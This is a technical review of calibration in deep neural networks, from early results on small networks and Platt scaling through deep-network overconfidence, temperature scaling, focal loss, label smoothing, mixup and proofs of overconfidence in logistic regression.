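# Theories of calibration in deep neural networks and their uses

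## What calibration is, and the first results on neural networks (to 2005)

In statistics and machine learning, calibration is the agreement between the probabilities that a forecaster or model assigns to events and how often those events occur. If a weather service is calibrated, rain falls on about 30% of the days for which it forecast a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, if a neural network that detects disease in medical scans is calibrated, about 80% of the scans to which it assigns an 80% chance of disease show disease.

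Calibration matters because people act on a network's probabilities as well as its answers. A hospital may want a doctor to look at every scan the network is unsure about, and a driverless car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera system gives only a 60% chance that the road is clear. Rules like these go wrong if the probabilities are too high. Deep neural networks pass their input through many layers of simple computing units and learn from examples. Some are badly overconfident, while others are calibrated even though nobody tried to make them so. Theories of calibration are meant to explain this difference, using definitions and results that mostly predate deep learning.

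### Confidence and calibration

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image or a patient's record, to one of several classes. A probabilistic classifier gives a probability for each class. A neural network computes a number for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the probability of one class is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the sigmoid function.

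For the two-class case, let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let f(X) be the probability of Y = 1 that the classifier predicts for input X. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

for every value p that it outputs. The condition pools all inputs that receive the same prediction and constrains only their average. A group of patients who all receive 0.5 satisfies it if half of them were certain to fall ill and the other half certain to stay well.

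With many classes, the full condition applies to the whole list of probabilities. Among inputs that receive exactly the list 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, the three classes must occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. This is hard to check with a thousand classes, since hardly any two inputs receive the same list. Researchers therefore often use a weaker condition that concerns only the top answer. The probability a model gives its top answer is its confidence, and Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, require a fraction p of predictions with confidence p to be correct. Out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, we expect 80 to be right. A model that always outputs 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 meets this condition if the first class occurs 60% of the time, even if the second occurs 10% of the time and the third 30%.

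A model is overconfident where its confidence exceeds the accuracy it reaches at that confidence, and underconfident where its confidence falls short.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A finite test set does not give these conditional frequencies directly, because confidence is continuous and almost every prediction has a different value. The usual solution is to sort predictions into bins, such as ten intervals of width 0.1, and compare the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds. A large gap may therefore come from only a few predictions.

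Expected calibration error (ECE), which Naeini and colleagues introduced in 2015, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n the number of all predictions. The value depends on how one draws the bins, one of several flaws that later measures try to repair. Where a single bad region would be dangerous, one can report the largest gap in any bin instead of the average.

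The rest of the definitions can use one example, a model that makes only two different predictions about a yes-or-no event. In half of the cases it predicts 0.9, and the event happens in 80% of them. In the other half it predicts 0.6, and the event happens in 60% of them. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, each with weight one half, so the ECE is 0.05, all of it from overconfidence in the first group.

### Proper losses

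Training a network means adjusting its internal parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction was once the outcome is known. Calibration does not appear in the usual losses, but there is reason to hope for it because these losses are proper. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) defines a loss as proper if no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true probability. The loss is strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher expected loss.

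Squared loss is (y − p)², where p is the prediction and y the outcome, 0 or 1. Weather forecasters know it as the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. Suppose that the event's true probability is q. The expected loss of predicting p is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the prediction, and the first is zero only at p = q. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Its expected value is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and its slope in p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)). The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the minimum is again at p = q.

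Some sensible-looking losses, such as the absolute error |y − p|, do not behave this way. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q). When the true probability q is 70%, this keeps falling as p rises to 1, so a model that minimised it would predict the event with certainty.

Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, extended the argument to networks with any number of classes. They split the expected squared loss into the mean squared distance between the outputs and the true class probabilities, and a variance that the network cannot influence. Minimising the loss therefore moves the outputs towards the true class probabilities given the input. They proved the same for cross-entropy. Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook already contained the two-class result for squared loss. Matching the true probabilities for every input is a stronger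 condition than calibration, which concerns only averages over inputs that share a prediction.

They drew practical advice from it. Outputs far from 0 and 1 may just mean that the classes overlap, though engineers at the time often took them as a sign that a network needed more training. If the outputs are true probabilities, users can also adjust them to new class frequencies without retraining. For example, if half of the training cases had a disease but only 1% of a clinic's patients do, the user divides each output by its class's share in the training data, multiplies by its share in the clinic, and rescales the results to add up to one. An output of 0.9 for the disease then becomes about 0.08.

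The proofs, however, concern the expected loss over unlimited data. They also assume that the network is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities and that training finds them. In practice, training lowers the average loss on a finite sample. A network that can memorise its training labels can bring that average close to zero by giving each label a probability near one, whatever the true probabilities are.

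To see how much this mattered in practice, Richard and Lippmann ran simulations on artificial problems with one numerical input, where they knew the true probabilities. Their main network was a multilayer perceptron, a plain network in which each layer feeds the next, with a single hidden layer of 24 units. They trained it on 4,000 examples per class, showing it each example once. Its outputs followed the true probabilities closely where examples were plentiful and less closely where they were rare. The outputs also added up to nearly one, although nothing in the training forced them to. The fit was worse with 1,000 examples per class, and also with 12 or 4 hidden units. Squared loss and cross-entropy did about equally well, but both needed a careful choice of step size. The simulations show that small networks can learn true probabilities, but they don't show how often this happens on real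 data, because the problems are toy ones and the evidence consists of plotted curves.

### Calibration error and refinement error

A proper loss rewards both calibration and telling cases apart, and the average loss splits exactly into one term for each. Take all cases that receive the same prediction p, and let c be the frequency with which the event happens among them. The same algebra as before shows that their average squared loss is (p − c)² + c(1 − c). Averaging the first term over all cases gives the calibration error, and averaging the second gives the refinement error. In the example, the values are as follows.

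| Cases | Prediction | Frequency | Squared loss | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| Second half | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 |
| All | | | 0.205 | 0.005 | 0.200 |

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, explain the split by dividing forecasting into two tasks, sorting cases into groups and labelling each group with a probability. Calibration error measures how wrong the labels are, and refinement error measures how mixed the groups are. Relabelling cannot reduce refinement error. In the example, changing the label 0.9 to 0.8 removes the calibration error of 0.005 and leaves a loss of 0.20. To reduce the loss further, the model would need more information about the inputs so that it could separate the more likely cases in each group from the less likely ones.

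Sanders introduced the split for squared loss in 1963, and Bröcker extended it to proper losses in general in 2009. For cross-entropy, the calibration part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the refinement part is the entropy of the outcome within each group. With natural logarithms, the example has a cross-entropy of 0.609, made up of 0.022 calibration error and 0.587 refinement error. Cross-entropy is much more sensitive than squared loss to extreme overconfidence. If the model had predicted 0.99 for the first group instead of 0.9, that group's squared loss would have risen from 0.170 to 0.196, while its cross-entropy would have risen from 0.545 to 0.929.

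Berta and colleagues restate the split in terms of correction after training. Refinement error is the lowest loss that can be reached by applying a fixed function to the model's outputs, and calibration error is how much the best such function reduces the loss. This suggests a way to estimate both errors, even during training.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In the example the event happens in 70% of all cases, so a model that ignores its input and always predicts 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but it is useless for deciding which cases deserve attention. Its squared loss is 0.21, slightly more than the 0.205 of the miscalibrated model. Foster and Hart give a starker example. Suppose that it rains every other day. A forecaster who correctly alternates between 100% and 0% is calibrated and has a squared loss of 0. Another who forecasts 50% every day is also calibrated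 but has a squared loss of 0.25. A third, who forecasts 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days, separates the two perfectly but is miscalibrated, with a squared loss of 1/16. Foster and Hart conclude that one should judge expertise by the whole loss and not by calibration alone.

### Weather forecasters, support vector machines and small networks

Much of this vocabulary comes from weather forecasting. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid called a forecaster well calibrated if events given a probability of, say, 30% occur 30% of the time in the long run. He cited a 1977 study in which Murphy and Winkler found that experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated. He remarked that this did not make their forecasts good, since a forecaster who always gave the long-term frequency of rain would also be well calibrated.

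Dawid's main result was that coherent forecasters, whose probabilities obey the laws of probability theory, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run if they learn each day's outcome before making the next forecast. They must be just as certain of being calibrated on any infinite selection of days, such as those that follow a rainy day, provided that the choice of each day does not depend on that day's outcome. This is a much harder test than ordinary calibration, and the forecaster who gives 50% every day in alternating weather fails it. Dawid found the theorem troubling because no realistic person is that certain of being calibrated.

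The certainty is also unwarranted. Oakes (1985) showed that any fixed forecasting rule is miscalibrated for some possible weather, which one can construct by setting each day's true chance of rain to something other than the forecast. Foster and Vohra (1998) showed that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can guarantee calibration whatever the weather, without knowing anything about it. This is a further reason not to take calibration as proof of knowledge.

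Dawid mentions a common suggestion for correcting a forecaster's probabilities, found for instance in a 1958 paper by Cox. If rain follows 20% of the 30% forecasts, one reads "30%" as 20%. Dawid objected that coherent forecasters who see their results every day cannot consistently do this to their own forecasts, which already take the record into account. The objection does not apply to a classifier that stops learning after training, because its errors stay the same and somebody else can measure and correct them.

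Platt (1999) did this for support vector machines, a popular kind of classifier at the time. A support vector machine computes a score whose sign gives the class, but the score is not a probability. One alternative was to train a similar model directly on a likelihood criterion. That gives up sparsity, the convenient property that the finished classifier depends on only some of the training examples. Platt kept the machine as it was and passed its score s through a sigmoid with two adjustable numbers:

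P(Y = 1) ≈ 1/(1 + exp(A·s + B)).

One chooses A and B to minimise cross-entropy, preferably on data that the support vector machine was not trained on. To reduce overfitting, Platt replaced the targets 1 and 0 with slightly softer values. Lin, Lin and Weng's *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* gives these as (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for positive examples and 1/(N₋ + 2) for negative ones, where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 98 positive examples, the upper target is 0.99. The paper also proves that the fitting problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one, and corrects a mistake in Platt's published code.

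Platt scaling can be applied to a network by using the network's logit as the score, without changing its parameters. As long as A is negative, a higher score still means a higher probability, so the correction preserves the ranking of cases and therefore the refinement error. It can only correct distortions that roughly follow a sigmoid. Isotonic regression, which Zadrozny and Elkan applied to classifiers in 2002, can fit any step function that never decreases, so it is more flexible but needs more data.

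In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005), Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana examined how much various classifiers needed such corrections. Platt scaling helped support vector machines and boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees) most, since their predictions showed the S-shaped distortion that a sigmoid removes. It helped multilayer perceptrons less, because they were already well calibrated. Guo and colleagues summarise this as a finding about neural networks in general on two-class tasks. Berta and colleagues instead count small multilayer perceptrons among the models that needed correcting, citing the 2005 paper and several others. Guo and colleagues' reading seems to fit the 2005 results better. It also fits the 1991 theory, at least for the contrast with support vector machines, whose training does not minimise a proper loss. But the networks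 were small and the tasks had only two classes, and neither the experiments nor the proofs showed that networks large enough to memorise their training data would be well calibrated.

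## Deep image classifiers are found overconfident (2017 to 2020)

By 2017 the best image classifiers had a hundred or more layers and were large enough to memorise their training data. Guo and colleagues tested such networks and were surprised to find that most were overconfident.

Their best-known comparison uses CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, classified 55% of the test images correctly, and its average confidence was close to that. A 110-layer ResNet, a 2016 design in which signals can skip layers, classified 72% correctly, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. The table gives some of their other results. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of photographs and ImageNet has a thousand. SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street, and 20 Newsgroups contains articles to be sorted by topic. The last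 column shows the effect of temperature scaling, a correction explained below.

| Data | Network | Test error (%) | ECE (%) | ECE after temperature scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 44.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 27.8 | 16.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet, 5 layers | 15.6 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 6.2 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 22.3 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
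| SVHN | ResNet, 152 layers | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Word-averaging network, 3 layers | 20.1 | 8.0 | 4.1 |

Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so an overconfident network's ECE cannot exceed its test error. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet's ECE of 4.6% is about three quarters of its test error, while LeNet's 3.0% is about a fifth. The two networks differ much more by this ratio than by ECE alone. The low ECE on SVHN partly reflects the network's low error rate there.

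Guo and colleagues then varied one feature of a network at a time. On CIFAR-100, ECE grew substantially as they added layers to a ResNet or widened its layers. Batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that had gone out of fashion, improved calibration. In the 110-layer ResNet, ECE kept falling as they increased weight decay well past the amount that gave the best accuracy.

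They wrote that they could not claim causality, and left it to future work to explain why these features improve accuracy while harming calibration. Their experiments show that the features affected calibration in the networks tested, but not how. The trend toward worse calibration in larger networks did not hold for several later families.

### Growing logits

Guo and colleagues suggested a mechanism that sets in late in training, when the network already classifies almost all of its training examples correctly. The training error can then barely fall, but scaling up all the logits still lowers the cross-entropy. This raises the network's confidence on both training examples and new inputs without changing its answers. On new inputs that the network gets wrong, the larger logits increase the loss.

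Test loss can rise during training even as test error falls. Suppose a two-class network is right on all of its training examples and 90% of test examples, and every logit is either 2 or −2. Its confidence is always 0.88, slightly below its test accuracy. The loss is 0.127 on a correct answer and 2.127 on a wrong one, so the test loss averages 0.327. If further training doubles the logits, confidence rises to 0.98. The loss on a correct answer, and therefore the training loss, falls to 0.018. But the loss on a wrong answer rises to 4.018, which raises the average test loss to 0.418. Even if test accuracy also rose to 92%, the test loss would be 0.338, still above the original 0.327.

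The argument depends on the network having memorised its training data. If it also got 10% of its training examples wrong, its training loss would equal its test loss, and doubling the logits would raise both, so training would undo the change. This may be why small networks, which cannot fit all their training data, tend to be better calibrated.

Guo and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in the training curves of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Test error and test loss both dropped when they reduced the size of the training steps after 250 epochs (passes through the data). The loss then climbed while the error fell from 29% to 27%. They interpreted this as continued overfitting that affected the network's probabilities but not its answers.

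Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, examined this stage of training in a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They computed the test loss separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images. Late in training, the loss kept falling on the correctly classified images but rose on the misclassified ones, as the network grew more confident in its mistakes. ECE rose at the same time. The network's confidence on the training images also kept increasing after it had classified all of them correctly.

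This is good evidence that logits grow and that their growth harms calibration, but the theory is incomplete because it does not predict how overconfident a particular network will be. *h-calibration* (2025) still describes the link between overconfidence and overfitting as hypothesised or empirically observed. *Don't Just Blame Over-Parametrization for Over-Confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proved for linear models that overconfidence does not require an enormous number of parameters.

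### Temperature scaling

If training has made all the logits too large by roughly the same factor, dividing them by that factor should repair the probabilities. Guo and colleagues proposed exactly this, as the simplest extension of Platt scaling to many classes. Temperature scaling replaces the probability of class k by

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the z's are the logits and T, the temperature, is one positive number for all classes and all inputs. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. One chooses T to minimise cross-entropy on held-out data. The training data would not do, because on examples that the network has memorised the loss is lowest when T is as close to zero as possible.

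Dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order, and the class with the largest logit always gets the largest probability. The top answer and the accuracy therefore stay the same. As with Platt scaling, the refinement error does not change either, because reversing the division recovers the old probabilities.

To see what the fitted temperature does, write λ for 1/T. The loss on an example whose true class is y is

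−λz_y + log Σⱼ exp(λzⱼ)

and its slope in λ is Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ − z_y. At the minimum the slopes add up to zero over the held-out examples. This means that the logit of the true class is, on average, what the model's own probabilities would lead one to expect. In the example with doubled logits, give the chosen class a logit of 4 and the other class 0. The true class then has an average logit of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and a model with confidence p would lead one to expect 4p. The two agree at p = 0.9, which requires a temperature of 4/ln 9, or about 1.82. The test loss drops from 0.418 to 0.325, the lowest value possible for a model that is equally confident about everything.

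Guo and colleagues derived the formula from the same condition. Many sets of probabilities satisfy it, and they looked for the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly across the classes as the condition allows. In the solution, log pₖ equals λzₖ plus a constant shared by all classes, so the probabilities are the softmax of the logits divided by T, where T = 1/λ.

Although temperature scaling fits only a single number, it cut the 110-layer ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3% and its cross-entropy from 1.50 to 1.04. Since temperature scaling removes only calibration error, such error made up at least 30% of the ResNet's original cross-entropy. LeNet's cross-entropy fell by only about 0.5%, from 1.664 to 1.656.

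More flexible corrections mostly did no better on images. Vector scaling can use a different factor for each class, but it ended up with almost the same factor for all of them. Matrix scaling, which can also mix the logits of different classes, overfitted the held-out data and raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5%. Histogram binning replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin. It lowered the ECE to 2.7%, but it changed many of the predicted classes, which raised the test error from 27.8% to 34.8%.

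These results fit the proposed mechanism well, because logits that grew uniformly would end up too large by a common factor. The best temperature also rose steadily during training. But a temperature is only right for data that resemble the held-out set, and Mukhoti and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it no longer calibrates a network when the inputs change.

### Focal loss, label smoothing and mixup

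Other researchers tried to keep the logits from growing in the first place. Mukhoti and colleagues did so with focal loss, which Tsung-Yi Lin and others had devised in 2017 for detecting objects in images. If p is the probability of the correct class, focal loss is

−(1 − p)^γ · log p

with γ usually between 1 and 5. The first factor shrinks the loss on examples that the network already gets right with high confidence. Mukhoti and colleagues proved that the slope of the loss, which determines how far an example moves the parameters, equals the slope of cross-entropy times

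(1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) · log p.

With γ = 3, this multiplier is 1.13 at p = 0.2 but about 0.004 at p = 0.9, so confident examples do almost nothing to increase the logits. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the last layer's weights were at first larger with focal loss than with cross-entropy but ended up smaller. The order reversed at about the time the cross-entropy network became miscalibrated.

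For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the ECE was 17.5% with cross-entropy and 4.5% with a version of focal loss that varies γ from example to example. The test error was about 23% in both cases. But focal loss is not a proper loss. With γ = 1 and a true probability of 0.9, the expected loss is lowest at a prediction of about 0.77. Focal loss seems to reduce the ECE because its bias towards underconfidence offsets the overconfidence from memorising labels, but the two are not guaranteed to cancel.

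Label smoothing changes the targets instead. It takes a small share α of the target probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes, so the correct class has a target of 1 − α + α/K rather than 1. The loss is then lowest at finite logits. With two classes and α = 0.2, the targets are 0.9 and 0.1, and the loss is lowest at a logit of about 2.2. This corresponds to 90% confidence, which is ideal for a network with 90% test accuracy but would make one with 97% accuracy underconfident.

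Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that label smoothing calibrated a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 almost as well as temperature scaling. The ECE was 15.0% with ordinary training, 2.4% with label smoothing and 2.1% with temperature scaling. The gap between the two methods was wider on ImageNet, where label smoothing lowered the ECE from 7.1% to 3.5% and temperature scaling lowered it to 2.2%.

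They also noticed that label smoothing packed the training images of each class into a tight cluster in the last hidden layer, which erased most of the information about how much an image resembles other classes. This harmed the small "student" networks they trained to imitate the outputs of larger "teachers" on handwritten digits. A teacher trained with label smoothing made fewer errors than one trained with another regulariser (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student made more errors than the other teacher's student (0.91% against 0.74%).

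Mixup trains the network on blends of two random images and blends their labels in the same proportion. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog", which the network can match with a difference of only 0.85 between the two logits. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, found that this improved calibration on several image collections, including ImageNet, although very strong blending made the networks underconfident. Blended images also make it hard to memorise the training set, so the benefit could have come from the images alone. To test this, they blended the images but gave each blend the full label of the image that contributed more, and the benefit disappeared. This is some of the best evidence that training towards probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 contributes to overconfidence.

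### After recalibration

In practice one can apply temperature scaling to any of these networks, so their calibration should be compared after scaling. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, trained 32-layer ResNets on three image collections and a smaller network on 20 Newsgroups, five times for each method. The table gives the average ECE in percent before and after temperature scaling.

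| Data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

Before temperature scaling, cross-entropy gave the worst calibration on all four datasets. After scaling, it gave the best calibration on the image datasets, though only by a small margin on CIFAR-100, and on 20 Newsgroups only a penalty on large logits beat it. With histogram binning instead of temperature scaling, cross-entropy had the lowest average ECE on all four.

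Wang and colleagues argue that the changed losses lower confidence on both easy and hard examples, which blurs the difference between them. They recorded when in training the network learned each example for good and compared this with the example's final logits. The logits covered a wide range with cross-entropy, but with label smoothing they clustered together regardless of when the network had learned each example.

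Suppose half of the test cases are easy, with 98% accuracy, and half are hard, with 82%. A network that assigns 0.9 confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero and a cross-entropy of 0.325. A second network's logits are twice as large as they should be, so its confidence is above 0.999 on the easy cases and 0.95 on the hard ones. It is overconfident, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2 corrects its confidence to 0.98 and 0.82 and lowers the cross-entropy to 0.285. No function of the first network's outputs can do this, because they do not distinguish the two groups. A related problem, reported by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, is that most calibration methods are useless or even harmful for detecting wrong answers.

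The case against focal loss is weaker than the case against label smoothing. Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each method to minimise ECE before temperature scaling, which may not be the best strength after it. On CIFAR-100, their focal loss setting also lowered accuracy by four percentage points. Mukhoti and colleagues used a milder setting, and focal loss did better than cross-entropy after temperature scaling in all eleven of their comparisons, though sometimes by very little. In the same eleven comparisons, label smoothing did worse than cross-entropy after temperature scaling, as Wang and colleagues also found later.

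Wang and colleagues also tried a reversed focal loss, which gives extra weight to confident examples. It mostly made overconfidence worse. After temperature scaling, however, it beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not on SVHN. On 20 Newsgroups, a mild version of ordinary focal loss was best.

Newer experiments broadly support the finding for images. Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration*, combined a network's usual last layer with a second one whose confidence they could adjust. On CIFAR-100 this reduced the ECE from 21.6% to 4.2%. After temperature scaling, the ordinary network had a lower ECE than the new method on CIFAR-100 (3.1% against 4.0%), but the new method's was still slightly lower on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

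*Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) compared eight training methods. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the spread in ECE between methods was 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points before temperature scaling, depending on the setting, and 0.5 to 1.1 points after it. The paper's main measure was cross-entropy on test data, which also reflects lost information. By that measure, after temperature scaling, label smoothing was worse than ordinary training in all five image settings but clearly better on 20 Newsgroups. Focal loss was better than ordinary training in the four CIFAR settings, though in three of them the difference was smaller than the variation between runs, and it was worse on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

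Their own method penalises a network for making different predictions on examples that it represents similarly. After temperature scaling, it had the lowest test loss in seven of eight settings with images or tabular data. On CIFAR-100 with a 50-layer ResNet, the loss was 0.794, against 0.849 for ordinary training. The method usually raised accuracy too. A change to training can therefore still help after recalibration if it makes the network better at telling examples apart, rather than only lowering its confidence.

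## Proofs of overconfidence in simple models (2019 to 2022)

Growing logits explain why a network that has memorised its training data becomes overconfident, but not how overconfident it becomes. One can calculate the amount for logistic regression, which is in effect a neural network without hidden layers. Its logit is a weighted sum of the input's features.

### Logistic regression

Bai and colleagues studied logistic regression under conditions that seem ideal for calibration. Each input x consists of d independent numbers that follow a standard normal distribution. The true probability of Y = 1 is σ(w\*·x), where σ is the sigmoid and w\*·x is the sum of the inputs weighted by the d true weights w\*. The learner sees n labelled examples and finds the weights ŵ that minimise cross-entropy, without regularisation. The model therefore has the right form, and the loss is proper. There are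 also many more examples than weights, so the model cannot memorise its training labels.

They proved that the fitted model is still overconfident at every confidence level p between 0.5 and 1. The proof covers the limit in which the number of training examples n and the dimension d both grow while d/n stays at a small constant. In this limit, the gap between confidence and accuracy is C_p · d/n plus smaller terms, where C_p is positive. For example, if w\* has length 1 and there are 100 training examples per dimension, the gap at 90% confidence is about 1.3 percentage points.

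The gap comes from errors in both the length and the direction of ŵ. Take all inputs for which the fitted model computes the logit z, and let θ be the angle between ŵ and w\*. The true logit of such an input is

(|w\*|/|ŵ|) · cos θ · z + |w\*| · sin θ · Z

where Z is a standard normal variable that differs from input to input. The fitted logit only reveals where x lies along the direction of ŵ. The true weights also depend on a direction at right angles to it, which the model misses, and this contributes the random term. To find how often the event really happens, one averages the sigmoid of the true logit over Z.

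Suppose that w\* has length 1, and that ŵ has length 1.3 and points 33 degrees away from w\*. This is roughly what the theory gives for ten training examples per dimension. When the model predicts 0.9, its logit is 2.20.

- Dividing by 1.3 corrects the length. The logit becomes 1.69, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84.
- Multiplying by the cosine of 33 degrees accounts for the part of ŵ that points the wrong way. The logit becomes 1.42, and the probability 0.80.
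- The true logits scatter around 1.42 with a standard deviation of 0.54. Above zero the sigmoid gets flatter and flatter, so a logit that is lower by 0.54 loses more probability than one that is higher by 0.54 gains. The average is therefore closer to one half, at 0.79.

The event thus happens in 79% of the cases to which the model gives 90%.

The fitted vector ŵ is too long because a finite sample of size n leaves error in each of the d directions. Errors at right angles to the true vector w\* tilt ŵ and, by Pythagoras' theorem, also lengthen it. Their combined squared length is proportional to d/n. The part of ŵ that points along w\* is also slightly too long.

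Classical statistics misses this bias because it keeps d fixed while n grows. The calibration gap then varies between training sets by order 1/√n and is about as likely to be negative as positive, while the bias, of order d/n, shrinks much faster. With 10,000 examples, 1/√n is 0.01. The bias term d/n is smaller than this when d is 10 (0.001) and larger when d is 1,000 (0.1).

In simulations with d = 100, Bai and colleagues varied d/n from 0.01 to 0.25, or from 10,000 examples down to 400. The model was overconfident every time, and more so with fewer examples. The calibration curves were almost identical to the theory's predictions, although the theory strictly applies only as d goes to infinity.

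They also tried real images, which are not normally distributed. They fitted a multi-class logistic regression to the raw pixels of five CIFAR-10 classes, with 25,000 training images and 3,072 features, and the fitted model was overconfident. They then replaced the true labels with labels drawn at random from that model's own probabilities, which made a logistic model exactly right, and fitted a new model to these labels. The new model was even more overconfident, so overconfidence can occur even when the model has the right form.

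The result depends on the shape of the sigmoid. Bai and colleagues extended the proof to other S-shaped curves, each with a matching loss, and showed that the model is overconfident wherever the curve above zero is getting flatter. Any curve that levels off at 1 must do so somewhere, so a model of this kind cannot be underconfident at every level. But it can be underconfident at some. They constructed a curve that gets steeper at first,

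½ + (z − sin z)/(4π) for z between −2π and 2π,

and in simulations it produced slight underconfidence for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. This shows that overconfidence is not a law of probability, though the exception is tiny and nobody would use this curve in practice.

The theorem shows that overconfidence does not always require memorisation, but it probably explains only a small part of the overconfidence of deep networks. The last layer of a network is a multi-class logistic regression on the features that the earlier layers compute. The 110-layer ResNet that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has only 64 such features, and there were 45,000 training images. If the features had been fixed in advance, a bias of order d/n would have been a fraction of a percentage point, whereas the measured ECE was 4.6%. But the earlier layers learned the features from the same images, which is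 how the network could fit nearly all of its labels, and the theorem does not cover features learned this way.

### Regularisation and temperature

Most people who use logistic regression add weight decay, a penalty that is usually λ/2 times the squared length of the weight vector. The fitted vector is too long, so shortening it should help. In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) calculated the penalty's effect for normally distributed inputs and labels that follow a probit curve (the cumulative normal distribution), which has almost the same shape as a sigmoid. As λ grows, the model goes from overconfident to underconfident.

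Users normally choose λ on held-out data to minimize either classification error or cross-entropy. Classification error depends only on the direction of ŵ, while calibration and cross-entropy also depend on its length. Since λ changes both length and direction, the λ that gives the best direction may leave ŵ too long.

Clarté and colleagues calculated that choosing λ to minimise cross-entropy gives almost the same test error as choosing it to minimise error. But the λ with the lowest cross-entropy usually made the model much less overconfident, and with few examples even slightly underconfident. With many examples and noisy labels, the λ with the lowest error gave better calibration. Better calibration did not guarantee better probabilities for individual inputs. Clarté and colleagues compared the model with the best predictor that the training data allow, which averages over all weight vectors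 in proportion to how plausible they are. Among inputs to which the model gave the same probability, the best predictor's probabilities varied more when λ minimised cross-entropy than when it minimised error.

They also analyzed the model without a penalty. At one noise level, the model could fit every training label if it had fewer than about 2.4 examples per dimension, and its weights then grew without limit. Such a model gives a probability of 0.75 only to inputs almost exactly on the boundary between the classes, where the event happens half the time, so it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. With more data, the gap shrinks only to about 0.1 points, because a sigmoid cannot match a probit curve exactly. Real data rarely follow a sigmoid exactly either, so more data alone is unlikely to remove the whole error.

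In both of these linear models, adding parameters means adding input dimensions, so one cannot tell which causes the overconfidence. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* by using a random features model, a network with one hidden layer whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so training changes only the last layer. Adding hidden units to this model adds parameters without changing the inputs.

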